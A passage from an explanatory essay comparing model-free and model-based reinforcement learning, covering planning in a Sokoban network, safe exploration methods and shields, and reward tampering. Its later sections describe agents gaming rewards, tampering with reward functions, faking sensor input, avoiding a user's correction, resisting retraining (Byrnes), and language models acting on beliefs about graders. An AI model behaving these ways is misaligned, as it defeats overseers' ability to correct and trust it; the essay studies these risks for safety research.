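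Bush and colleagues edited these plans to test whether the agent acts on them. They built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with patterns from untrained, random probes.

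| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for random probes had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but the trained probes did better at every layer. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on the plans that the probes detect.

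The plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, which resembles an efficient method called bidirectional search. In some examples, the network began with a direct route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. These observations come from selected examples, so they are weaker evidence than the results from editing. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied another network with the same design. It also found strong evidence of a plan that guides the agent's moves, but very limited evidence of search. It found no sign that the network held several plans at once and compared their values.

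Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and worked out how that network builds its plans. Each of its three layers has 32 channels, and each channel stores one number per square. They identified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. Many of these stand for a single direction, so a high number in a "right" channel means a box or the agent will move right from that square. When they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

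The weights that connect these channels contain part of a transition model. If a box will move right from one square, the weights pass activation to the next square on the right, where the push would put the box. Other weights do the same in reverse, starting from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it, so another route can replace it. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

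Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to get the network, which had trained on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 level. They did this by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4. They found the same mechanisms in four more networks that they had trained separately. They also found that although each step reduces the reward by 0.1, the path channels don't record the length of a route. The network usually prefers short routes because they connect a box with a target first, and the researchers could exploit this to make it choose a longer one.

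So model-free training can produce a network that plans with partial knowledge of its environment's transitions. The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not cover this case, because Sokoban has irreversible moves and the agent has only one kind of goal. The network could learn about those moves by making the same mistakes very many times, since the mistakes used up nothing but computing time.

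It isn't clear how far the finding extends. The game is deterministic, and the network stores its numbers in a grid that matches the board, which makes a route easy to represent and to find with a probe. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a more common type of network that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

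### Language-model agents

The Sokoban network began with random weights, so it must have learned everything it knew about the game from model-free training. A language model, by contrast, learns to predict a vast amount of text before any reward training begins. That text includes manuals, error messages and accident reports, which describe actions and their consequences, so the model can often predict what a command will do to a file or what will happen to a robot that falls down the stairs.

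One can ask a language model for such predictions in any order, so it can serve as a full world model, although the predictions vary in quality. Reward training with PPO or GRPO doesn't require the agent to consult them before acting. "Model-free" describes this last stage of training, so we can infer little from the term about what the finished agent contains.

The text resembles a fixed log of other people's experience, with the same gaps. An agent can learn from it that people slip on stairs, but not that one particular landing causes a fall on one trip in ten. A language-model agent has to pick up local facts like this from its own transcript, which serves as its memory. The result of Yamin and colleagues suggests that if two companies' computer systems look the same but need different commands, a competent agent has to work out from the transcript which one it is using and keep track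 of that.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues fits these agents only in part. They follow instructions, and Cifuentes's version allows for randomness in their choice of words. But some of their actions, such as deleting a file, may be irreversible, and their competence varies widely between tasks. The piecemeal approach of Lu and colleagues is more realistic here. They note that an online task often depends on one step, such as logging in or choosing the right version of a product. An agent that completes the task has shown at most that it understands the steps it took.

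Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, define a language-model agent's world model as the record it maintains of how its environment and tools work, what it can do itself and what the task requires. They propose to test whether an agent uses such a record by inserting different kinds of errors into the output of its tools. They call the agent's behaviour model-free if it repeats the same call after an error, and model-based if it recognises the type of error and changes its strategy. They don't report any results from the test. Like other behavioural tests, it could misclassify a model-free agent as model-based, because reward training may teach a fixed response to each common type of error without any prediction of consequences.

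The evidence on how complete these agents' knowledge is is mostly indirect. Upreti and colleagues cite TRIP-Bench, a test with up to 15 user turns and more than 150 tool calls, on which agents succeeded in at most half of the easy tasks and fewer than a tenth of the hardest ones. Such scores go out of date quickly as language models improve. They also don't show why an agent failed, since it may lack a fact about its environment, lose track of it over a long task or plan badly with it.

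Upreti and colleagues also describe MIRROR, a test that comes closer to measuring knowledge, but only an agent's knowledge of itself. It covered sixteen language models from eight developers. The models' knowledge of their own abilities often didn't carry over to new areas, and they failed to predict how they would do on tasks that combined several skills. Some had signals of their own reliability but didn't use them when choosing what to do. An agent may therefore not act on a correct prediction even when its language model contains one.

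## Avoiding harm while learning and acting

A robot that learns about the stairs by climbing them will fall on about one climb in ten. In simulation, a fall only wastes computing time, but in a real building it could break the robot or injure someone. The problem of learning without such accidents is called safe exploration. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to hit a post before it learns to avoid posts.

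### The first accident

Until a model-free robot falls, nothing in its experience distinguishes the stairs from a safe route with a reward of 10, so it keeps climbing. A robot that learns a model by counting does no better, because it estimates the risk at zero until it sees a fall. For both robots, the first fall comes on the tenth climb on average. The model helps only after the first fall, when the counting robot can immediately apply what it learned to every route that crosses the landing.

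To prevent its first fall, the robot needs information from somewhere other than its own accidents. Someone might give it a floor plan that marks the 10 per cent risk. It might learn from the records of other robots, some of which have already fallen. Or it might generalise from a similar but harmless event. For example, if its model takes the floor's grip as an input, the robot could predict a fall on a wet landing from a small slip in the hall.

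A model-free agent can also use some of this information. Q-learning can train on other robots' records, and a value network can generalise from one slippery place to another. But every agent needs some outside knowledge. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) describes safe learning as impossible in general without assumptions about the environment.

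### A limit on expected cost

Engineers usually express a safety requirement by adding a cost function to the Markov decision process, separate from the reward. The result is a constrained Markov decision process, and the task is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected return of policy π, J_c is its expected total cost over an episode, and d is the limit. The designer no longer has to decide how much reward a fall is worth.

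Suppose each of the robot's falls has a cost of 1 and no longer reduces the reward. The robot then earns 9 on average by taking the stairs and 6 by taking the corridor. If it takes the stairs with probability p, its expected return is 6 + 3p and its expected cost is 0.1p. With a limit of 0.02 falls per trip, the best policy is to take the stairs on one trip in five, which gives an expected return of 6.6 and an average of one fall in fifty trips.

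A robot that obeys this limit can therefore still fall. Average cost can stay low even when a few episodes go very badly. Wang and colleagues warn against confusing a limit on average cost with a limit on the probability of an accident or a rule that must hold on every trip.

Many model-free methods turn the limit into a price. They maximise

J_r − λ × (J_c − d)

where λ is a penalty weight. Training raises λ when the recorded cost exceeds the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is under the limit. This is the Lagrangian method, and PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with such a weight.

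The weight λ increases only in response to violations. Climbing gains the robot 3 in reward and incurs an average penalty of 0.1λ, so the robot stops climbing once λ passes 30. Suppose λ starts at 0 and changes after each trip by the number of falls minus 0.02. While the robot climbs every time, λ rises by an average of 0.08 per trip and reaches 30 after about 375 trips. By then the robot has fallen about 38 times, even if it responds perfectly to every change in λ. Updates ten times as large would reduce this to about 4 falls. A starting weight above 30 would prevent the early falls, but an engineer would need a rough idea of the risk to choose it.

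When violations become rare, the information that the weight depends on also becomes rare. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the main reason such methods often fail to eliminate violations completely.

A model-based agent can instead check the limit before it acts. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, add a cost predictor to the Dreamer world model, and one version of their agent plans as follows:

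1. It generates many candidate action sequences, some at random and some from a policy trained only for reward, and runs them through the world model.
2. It predicts the reward and cost of each sequence, and scales the cost up to the length of a whole episode.
3. If enough sequences stay under the limit, it discards the rest and ranks the remaining ones by reward. Otherwise, it ranks all of them by lowest cost.
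4. As in PETS, it refines the candidates over a few rounds and performs only the first action of the resulting plan.

A robot with the correct risk in its model would predict 0.1 falls for the stairs, compare this with the limit of 0.02, and take the corridor without ever having fallen. If the risk in its model were zero, the same check would let it take the stairs.

An agent can also combine a model with a penalty weight. Another version of SafeDreamer trains a policy on predicted rollouts and adjusts the penalty weight according to predicted costs, so the weight can rise without a real accident.

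### Training inside a learned simulator

Kazantzidis and colleagues compared learning in the environment with learning in a simulator of it. They used Car Racing, a video game in which a car earns 10 points for each new piece of track and loses 1 point for driving on the grass. The game stood for the real world, and the grass was the unsafe area.

Their model-free agent, DrQ-v2, learned by driving in the game and spent roughly 50,000 training steps on the grass. The other agents had no unsafe steps during training because they didn't drive in the game until training was over. The main one learned in three stages:

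1. A person drove 600 episodes of 1,000 steps each, mostly on the road but sometimes deliberately off it. A world model learned from the recorded images and actions, without any rewards.
2. The person drove for about five minutes inside this learned simulator, again visiting the grass on purpose.
3. The person compared 500 pairs of short clips from the simulated drives, judging first whether each was safe and, if both were, which was better. A reward model learned from these answers.

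The agent then drove in the game by planning with the world model and the reward model. DrQ-v2 averaged about 2,800 points in tests but sometimes drove onto the grass. When a second person supplied the answers for stage 3, the planning agent averaged 2,086 points over its test drives and never touched the grass. Agents that learned from preferences without the questions about safety spent more time on the grass. The simulator protected the agent during training, but the agent avoided the grass afterwards because of the human judgements.

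The comparison is somewhat unfair to model-free learning. DrQ-v2 had little reason to avoid the grass, since the penalty for a step there was a tenth of the reward for one new piece of track. A model-free agent with a limit on steps on the grass might have spent much less time there. The count of zero for the other agents also excludes the times the person drove onto the grass. Without those drives, the simulator would have had little information about the grass.

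The saving still looks real, because the planning agent did only slightly worse when its world model was trained on far less data, just 25 human drives. Those drives contain 25,000 steps in total, half as many as DrQ-v2 spent on the grass. With only 10 drives, the agent could barely drive.

The planning agent coped when only the grass or only the road changed colour, but did much worse when both did. Its safety also depended on the accuracy of the person's answers. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted more than about 15 per cent of the answers that involved an unsafe clip, the agent no longer stayed off the grass.

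### Costs during training and afterwards

Most other experiments use Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals or push objects while avoiding hazards. On five of these tasks, using camera images and 2 million training steps, SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier model-based method, with 94.3 per cent lower costs. The reward matters here because the robot starts in a safe place and could avoid all costs by standing still.

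Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, also recorded costs during training. Their agent, SPOWL, has both a cautious policy and a planner. It takes the planner's action only if it predicts that this action will bring at least as much reward as the policy's action and no more cost. Otherwise, it follows the policy. Over 60 per cent of its actions came from the planner.

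The table shows results for one task, in which a simple robot must reach goals among hazards. The last column is the average cost per step multiplied by the 5 million training steps.

| Agent | World model | Cost limit per episode | Return | Cost per test episode | Total cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOWL | Yes | Near zero | 26.9 | 1.5 | 67,000 |
| SafeDreamer | Yes | Near zero | 12.0 | 10.3 | 80,000 |
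| PPO-Lagrangian | No | 2 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 111,000 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | No | 25 | 14.5 | 19.7 | 181,000 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | None | 27.5 | 52.3 | 258,000 |

The safest agent still accumulated tens of thousands of units of cost before it became safe, which on a physical robot would mean a great many accidents. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL may violate its limits early in training.

TD-MPC2 has a world model but ignores costs, and it did worst on both measures of cost. So a model alone doesn't make an agent careful. The agent also needs a cost function and a rule for using it. Among the agents with cost limits, the model-based ones had lower costs, but part of the gap comes from differences in those limits. PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 25 had a cost of 19.7, which was within its limit. The version with a limit of 2 is the fairer comparison, and its total training cost was about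 1.7 times SPOWL's.

In a harder task with a more complicated body, Doggo, three of the four model-free agents ended with no costs, but none of the four earned any reward. SafeDreamer also had no costs, but its return was only 1.1, compared with 19.0 for SPOWL.

Latyshev and colleagues also found that a fixed limit on predicted cost can stop an agent from learning. Early in training, the agent predicts high costs for nearly everything because its policy is still poor, so a strict limit rules out almost every plan. A loose limit allows exploration but lets violations increase steeply. SPOWL instead compares each plan with what its current policy would do, so its standard becomes stricter as the policy improves.

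### Guarantees during learning

Some methods aim to satisfy the limit from the first episode. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, do this by combining caution about costs with curiosity about the environment:

1. The agent keeps every model that is plausible given its data so far.
2. For each policy, it calculates the expected cost under the worst of these models, and allows the policy only if that cost is within the limit.
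3. Among the allowed policies, it runs the one whose consequences it is least certain about.
4. It updates its models. As they become more certain, the agent can allow more policies.

After a set number of episodes, the agent stops exploring and chooses the allowed policy with the highest predicted reward. The curiosity in step 3 matters because an agent that pursues only reward may never gather the evidence it needs to add to its set of safe policies. The robot had this problem when it assumed the highest plausible risk of a fall and stayed in the corridor.

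As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The proof needs an environment that responds smoothly to actions, models whose margins of error are reliable, and at least one policy that is safe to begin with. They suggest getting that policy from a simulator or demonstrations. In simulated tests with a pendulum and with a pole balanced on a cart, the agent explored for ten episodes without incurring any cost. The same agent without its caution did incur costs, but reached a higher final reward.

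For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues had to relax the conditions. A neural network with random weights contains no information about safety, so they let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps before counting violations. This period represents practice in a controlled place, such as a padded room, and made up less than 5 per cent of the total data. Afterwards, there were far fewer violations than with competing methods. Hu, in *Understanding Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and its Application in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, similarly has the agent learn its model in an environment without constraints, and reports almost no violations once the constraints apply.

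Berkenkamp and colleagues define safety differently, as the ability to recover. They look for a region of attraction, a set of states from which the current policy always brings the system back to its target without letting it leave the set. They use a Lyapunov function v, which assigns 0 to the target and a positive number to every other state, like height above the bottom of a bowl. If every step from a state below a certain height leads downhill, the system can't rise above that height.

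Because the model's predictions are uncertain, the algorithm uses the highest plausible value of v after each step. Suppose v is now 4. If the model predicts that an action will bring v to 3, give or take 0.5, v will be at most 3.5, so the action passes. If the prediction is 3.8, give or take 0.5, v could rise to 4.3, so the action fails. The algorithm runs this check on a grid of states and adds a margin for the states in between. It then experiments where the model's predictions are least certain, but only with actions that keep the system in the region. The new data reduce the uncertainty, which allows the region to grow.

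In a simulated test, the algorithm improved a neural network that balances a pendulum upright, and the pendulum never fell. The guarantee holds with high probability, under four main assumptions:

- Similar states and actions lead to similar results, and engineers know a limit on how quickly the results can change.
- The model's margins of error contain the truth for all states and actions at once, with high probability.
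- Someone has supplied a suitable Lyapunov function.
- Someone has supplied a policy that is already safe close to the target.

A staircase violates the first assumption because a wheel just past the edge of a step behaves very differently from one just before it. According to As and colleagues, the method also requires a simulator that the agent can query freely, which rules out ordinary learning by live interaction.

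### Shielding

A separate system can also keep a learning agent safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), engineers write down a safety rule, such as a minimum water level in a tank, and a coarse description of what the environment might do. Before training starts, a program treats these as a game in which the environment always makes the worst possible move, and works out the states from which the agent can follow the rule indefinitely. A shield then blocks any action that could lead out of those states. It can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe.

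The shield has to plan ahead. Suppose a car is driving towards a cliff at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 25 metres to stop, so the shield has to intervene at least that far from the edge, before anything has gone wrong.

Shields work with many kinds of learner, including model-free ones. A shield can help a model-free agent avoid its first accident, but only because the shield contains knowledge of the environment. This knowledge need not include probabilities, which makes shields easier to build but also very cautious. A shield that forbids falling would keep the robot off the stairs even if the risk of a fall on the landing were one in a million.

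The description also has to cover everything the real environment can do. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop. A shield that intervenes only 25 metres from the edge would let the car go over at about 12 metres per second.

A learned world model can play a similar role. In the driving system of Hu and colleagues, the model estimates the risk of each candidate action, and the system changes its decision if the risk exceeds a threshold. The estimate combines the predicted cost with the model's uncertainty, so the system also treats unfamiliar situations as risky. Unlike a shield built from a correct description, this check can miss a danger that the model has not learned.

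### From a prediction error to a fall

The argument against relying on a model is that the agent's safety then depends on the accuracy of its predictions. Wang and colleagues trace how errors lead to harm through six stages, from gathering data to updating the model after the agent has acted.

Suppose a railing has made the robot's stairs safe except when the landing is wet. The robot should climb on dry days and take the corridor on wet ones. An error at any stage could make it fall:

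| Stage | What might go wrong on a wet day |
|---|---|
| Data and observations | The training data contain no wet landings, or today's camera image is out of date |
| State and memory | The robot sees the puddle but has lost track of it by the time it plans |
| Dynamics and imagination | The robot remembers the puddle, but its model predicts normal grip |
| Evaluation and planning | The model predicts a fall, but the cost function leaves out this kind of fall |
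| Action and control | The robot decides to stop, but the command reaches the wheels too late |
| Feedback and update | A safety system stops the robot, the log records a safe climb, and the updated model treats wet stairs as safe |

An error at one stage can also affect later stages. If the data contain no wet landings, the model must extrapolate to predict what happens on one. If its prediction is too optimistic, the stairs look like the best option, so the planner chooses them and the wheels carry out the plan as intended. Wang and colleagues attribute such an accident to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong, which here is the data.

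The last row is a particular risk for agents with shields. If the agent proposes one action and the shield substitutes another, the log has to record the action the machine performed. If it records the proposed action instead, the model learns, for example, that driving towards a cliff ends with the car safely stopped.

Some errors in a model don't change what the agent does. With the robot's original rewards, the break-even risk of a fall is about 3.6 per cent. If the robot estimates the risk at 5 per cent instead of the true 10, it is badly wrong but still takes the corridor. If it estimates 3 per cent, it takes the stairs. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a choice of this kind, such as which plans are allowed or which one ranks as safest. A model's average accuracy doesn't show how many of its errors are decision-critical.

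Most of the failures in the table could also happen to a model-free agent, since it can have an outdated image, a poor memory, an incomplete cost function or slow brakes. It doesn't predict grip separately, but its values can be wrong on a wet landing for the same reason. Model-based agents have the additional risk of model exploitation, so using the same model to choose a plan and to check its safety is a weak safeguard. If the model doesn't include falls, the planner will choose the stairs and the safety check will pass them. A shield with an independent source of information may catch the mistake.

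### Evidence from physical systems

The experiments above with SafeDreamer, ActSafe, SPOWL, Car Racing and the pendulum all took place in simulation. Kazantzidis et al. and Huang et al. both leave physical robots to future work.

Some of the best evidence of safe learning on real machines comes from methods without a model of transitions. These include a family of algorithms, described by As and colleagues, that use Bayesian optimisation to adjust a controller's settings. They learn how the settings affect performance and safety, and try only settings that are very likely to be safe. Researchers have tested them on several real systems, where they needed little data and stayed safe while learning. Berkenkamp and colleagues give the example of a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers. But these algorithms work only for simple controllers with a few settings, not for large neural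 networks, and they too have to start from a safe setting.

There is evidence for world models on physical machines, but it covers less of the problem. Wang and colleagues cite DayDreamer, which trained physical robots with a world model and showed that such learning is feasible, but not that it is safe. They also describe an experiment with a real quadcopter in which differences between predicted and observed behaviour revealed unexpected forces on the aircraft. Detecting these forces is useful for raising an alarm, but the experiment didn't show that the aircraft could then recover in time.

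Wang and colleagues reviewed 163 works and found few that trace an error from a prediction to its consequence. Studies of real systems often record what a machine did, but not its estimate of its situation or the other plans it evaluated. Without those records, an investigator can't tell whether a robot fell because its model was wrong about the wet floor or because its brakes responded too late.

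## What foresight changes when the reward is wrong

The robot fell on the stairs because it knew too little about them, but an agent that knows its environment perfectly can still do harm if its reward is a poor measure of what people want. Suppose the robot gets its reward of 6 for taking the corridor whenever a sensor at the charger detects a plug. It could game this badly designed reward by plugging in and leaving at once, with its battery still empty. It could also tamper with the reward by altering the program that computes it or by sending the sensor a false signal. Reward tampering means raising the recorded reward by changing the process that produces it instead of by doing the task.

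There is an argument that a world model makes such behaviour more likely, and another that it makes tampering avoidable. We can compare them by imagining a service terminal in the hall, where anyone who types the right eight-digit code can raise the reward at the charger from 6 to 1,000.

### Why a model might add danger

The case against giving such an agent a model has four steps:

1. Model-free training makes behaviour more likely only after the agent has tried it, or something similar, and received a reward.
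2. If an exploit takes a long and unusual sequence of actions, the agent has to perform the whole sequence by chance before training can reinforce it.
3. A planner can predict the reward of a sequence that it has never tried.
4. When the reward is wrong, some untried sequences earn a lot without doing the task, and a planner that searches for the highest predicted reward will choose them.

A robot that types random digits has one chance in 100 million of entering the code on each attempt. At one attempt a minute, it would need about 190 years on average, and until then its rewards would be the same at the terminal as at a blank wall. A planner whose model included the terminal's program could enter the code on its first visit.

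Step 2 is weaker than it looks because many exploits raise the reward in stages. If each correct digit raised the reward a little, a robot that worked out the digits one at a time would need at most 80 attempts. Similarly, if a grader favours long answers, a model-free agent can learn to write longer ones without predicting anything. Much also depends on what the agent tries. For example, an agent that had read the terminal's manual would not type at random. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, an essay on language-model training, points out that exploration determines which policies the reward function evaluates.

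### Why a model might add a safeguard

The opposite argument starts from the way a planner works:

1. A planner can predict future situations first and score them afterwards, so its designers can decide what does the scoring.
2. They can use the reward function as it stands at the moment of planning.
3. Changing the reward function tomorrow doesn't change the score that today's function gives to any situation.
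4. The planner therefore gains nothing by changing it.

Such a planner gives the robot's arrival at the charger a score of 6, whether or not the robot has typed the code. Typing takes eight extra steps, which would cut the present value of that reward to 43 per cent if γ is 0.9, so the robot walks past the terminal. A model-free robot can't make this calculation. It learns from the reward it receives, which is 1,000 once it has typed the code by chance.

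The two arguments conflict only over tampering. A planner that evaluates future outcomes with its current reward function will still plug in and leave with an empty battery if that function rewards doing so.

### Rocks, diamonds and a reward the agent can change

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) make the safeguard argument most carefully in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They call the method current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function, and trace it to a 2007 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber for programs that can rewrite their own source code.

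Their running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its designers want diamonds in a goal area, and no rocks. Two adjustable numbers set the reward at each step:

reward = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers intend θ_diamond to be +1 and θ_rock to be −1, but the agent starts with both signs reversed. Each number has its own tile on the grid, and stepping on a tile flips that number's sign. A user stands next to the agent's starting square. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user sets both numbers correctly, but the agent can also walk around the user.

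Leaving out all but one rock and one diamond, three plans earn the following at each step once the objects are in place:

| Plan | Recorded reward | Score under the initial function | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip θ_diamond so that both numbers are +1, then bring the rock and the diamond | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoid the user and bring the rock | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Pass the user and bring the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

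An ordinary reward maximiser adds up future rewards as the reward function of the time will compute them. A current-RF agent adds them up as the present function computes them:

ordinary: R(s₁; θ₁) + R(s₂; θ₂) + …

current-RF: R(s₁; θ₀) + R(s₂; θ₀) + …

Here θ₀ is the pair of numbers in effect when the agent plans, and s₁ and s₂ are the states it predicts. The ordinary agent picks the first plan, which gives it a reward of 2 per step, but the current-RF agent values that plan at 0.

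Both agents can be planners. In Everitt and colleagues' pseudo-code, the ordinary agent predicts the future rewards of every policy and picks the policy with the highest total. If its predictions are good, it will find the tampering plan sooner than a model-free agent would. A world model alone therefore does not prevent tampering. The designers also need a separate reward function and predicted states that it can score. MuZero's model predicts rewards directly from hidden states that need not correspond to anything recognisable, so there is no obvious place to insert a separate reward function.

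### An agent that foresees its own correction

A current-RF agent replans at every step using its current reward function. If someone changes the function, the agent may undo its own work. For example, it might push rocks into the goal area and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two designs by whether the agent takes such changes into account.

A "TI-considering" (time-inconsistency-considering) agent predicts that it will start collecting diamonds if it passes the user. Its current reward function values a diamond in the goal area at −1, so it walks around the user and gathers rocks. It doesn't tamper to raise its reward, but it protects a bad reward function from the person who would have fixed it. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would tend to preserve their goals because a change would lead to outcomes that are worse by their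 current goals.

A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as though it would keep pursuing rocks even if the two numbers changed. It calculates that it loses nothing by passing the user, so it takes no detour. The user then corrects it, and it gathers diamonds.

This success is partly due to the layout. The agent has no reason to avoid or visit the user, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would just deliver rocks. It would also make no effort to protect a good reward function from an accident. Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function or to let people change it.

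A different approach makes the agent learn what the user wants in a way that its own actions can't bias. In one version, the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's messages as evidence about it. In the gridworld, this agent goes to the user as soon as it can. But nobody observes the intended reward, so the designers must specify in advance how the user's messages relate to it. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. In another version, the agent predicts which reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed a harmless fixed policy, and pursues that one.

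| Planner | What it does in the gridworld | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything | Tampers whenever tampering pays |
| Current-RF, foresees changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Protects a bad reward function |
| Current-RF, ignores changes | Passes the user and collects diamonds | Doesn't seek correction or guard a good function |
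| Learns the intended reward from the user | Visits the user, then collects diamonds | Misreads the evidence, or presses the user for more |
| Predicts what the user would have installed | Collects diamonds | Ignores a correction made only because of what the agent did |

These results describe theoretical optimal agents and rest on assumptions that a real system could break. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or programs can read the function, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. For agents that foresee changes, the function must also carry no information about how the environment works. Otherwise an agent might change it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

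Everitt and colleagues mention that model-free agents may resemble these designs in one way. Earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore later interference with the agent's actions, while some variants of Sarsa may take it into account. Q-learning's target assumes that the agent will take the best next action in its table, even if someone is about to override it. But Q-learning still learns from the recorded reward, so a robot that had typed the code once would learn to type it again.

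### False signals to a sound reward function

Scoring the future with today's reward function doesn't help if the agent falsifies that function's input. In another version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four squares, and the reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. Two tiles add a fake diamond or a fake rock to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. The best plan for an ordinary agent is to cover its whole view with fake diamonds and then go to the goal area. A current-RF agent would do the same, because the plan falsifies the reward function's input without changing the function.

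A world model can also help here. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward function should take the agent's beliefs as input instead of its camera image. In the gridworld, adding a fifth picture removes all the pictures and reveals what they hid, so a model that predicts future images accurately must track the real diamond's location even while a picture hides it. A reward function that takes this belief as input would give no reward for the fakes.

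The reward function would have to interpret the agent's belief correctly, however. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that represents 90 per cent confidence in one state as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model that represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. The agent's observations must also reveal the truth at least some of the time, since its beliefs can't contain information it never received. And an agent that foresees changes to its model may try to prevent people from retraining it.

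Even if all of this worked, the designers would still need a good reward function. Everitt and colleagues do not solve that problem, and a much more pessimistic account of model-based agents starts from it.

### Byrnes's planner with the wrong values

In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), Steven Byrnes expects artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can learn to do most things people do, to be a model-based reinforcement learner. It would learn a world model, a value function and a planner, while programmers would write a fourth part that calculates the reward used to train the value function. Byrnes sees MuZero as an early example of this design and thinks the human brain works in roughly the same way. His 2022 essay series, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, develops the account at much greater length.

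In this design, the planner pursues what the value function rates highly, which may differ from what the reward function rewards. The two functions take different inputs. The reward function might check whether someone is pressing a button, while the value function assigns values to concepts in the world model, including many that the reward function doesn't evaluate, such as the idea of rewriting one's own reward function. The history of rewards can't determine which concepts the agent should come to value. If the agent was caught every time it lied, the history fits both a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught. Every possible history also fits a value function that assigns high value to the reward signal itself.

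Byrnes lists several other ways the values can go wrong. The agent may credit the wrong cause for a reward, as superstitious people do. Its concepts may change as it learns, so that a goal such as "do what I want" no longer refers to anything definite once the agent discovers that people want contradictory things. It may also interfere with its own training to protect its goals, much as people leave their phones in another room so that they keep working.

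That last possibility connects Byrnes's account with the gridworld. Byrnes's agent uses its current values to judge a plan to alter its training, as a current-RF agent does, and it foresees how the training would change it. If its values are slightly wrong, it has a reason to prevent training from correcting them. For example, a programmer might want an agent to do whatever the programmer wants, which happens to include solving climate change. If training gives the agent an independent desire to solve climate change, the agent has a reason to resist if the programmer later changes their mind.

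Byrnes presents this as the default outcome, also assuming that more and more groups become able to build such systems. He argues from a proposed design without experiments, and parts of the argument depend on how the value function generalises. But he does identify a gap in the safeguard argument. Designers can have a planner score the future with its present reward function only if they wrote that function and the planner uses it. The planner in Byrnes's agent uses learned values instead of a function the designers wrote.

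The usual objection to concluding that model-free agents are safer is that they are safe only as long as they are incapable. A robot that can't work out an eight-digit code also can't work out an unfamiliar repair, and the people who train agents generally want them to solve unfamiliar problems. Training for that ability may also produce the foresight that the label "model-free" seems to rule out, as it did in the Sokoban network that learned to plan.

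### Language models and what they believe about graders

Companies train language models with model-free algorithms, but the models start this training with knowledge from text, including text about how companies grade language models. This makes them a practical test of the danger argument, because step 2 implies that they should repeat only exploits they have already tried.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measures how much this knowledge affects behaviour. The paper calls a language model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't reveal this, because a model that tries to please the grader and one that tries to help the user act alike whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. Reading the model's written reasoning isn't enough, since a model can act on a belief without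 stating it. Describing the grader in the prompt isn't enough either, because the model may recognise that it is being tested, and OpenAI reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

Their method changes the beliefs by further training:

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe what two authorities prefer. In one set, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer the alternative.
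2. They generate a second set with the preferences swapped.
3. They train one copy of the language model on each set. The documents describe only preferences, never how an AI model responds to them.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each copy uses a given style.

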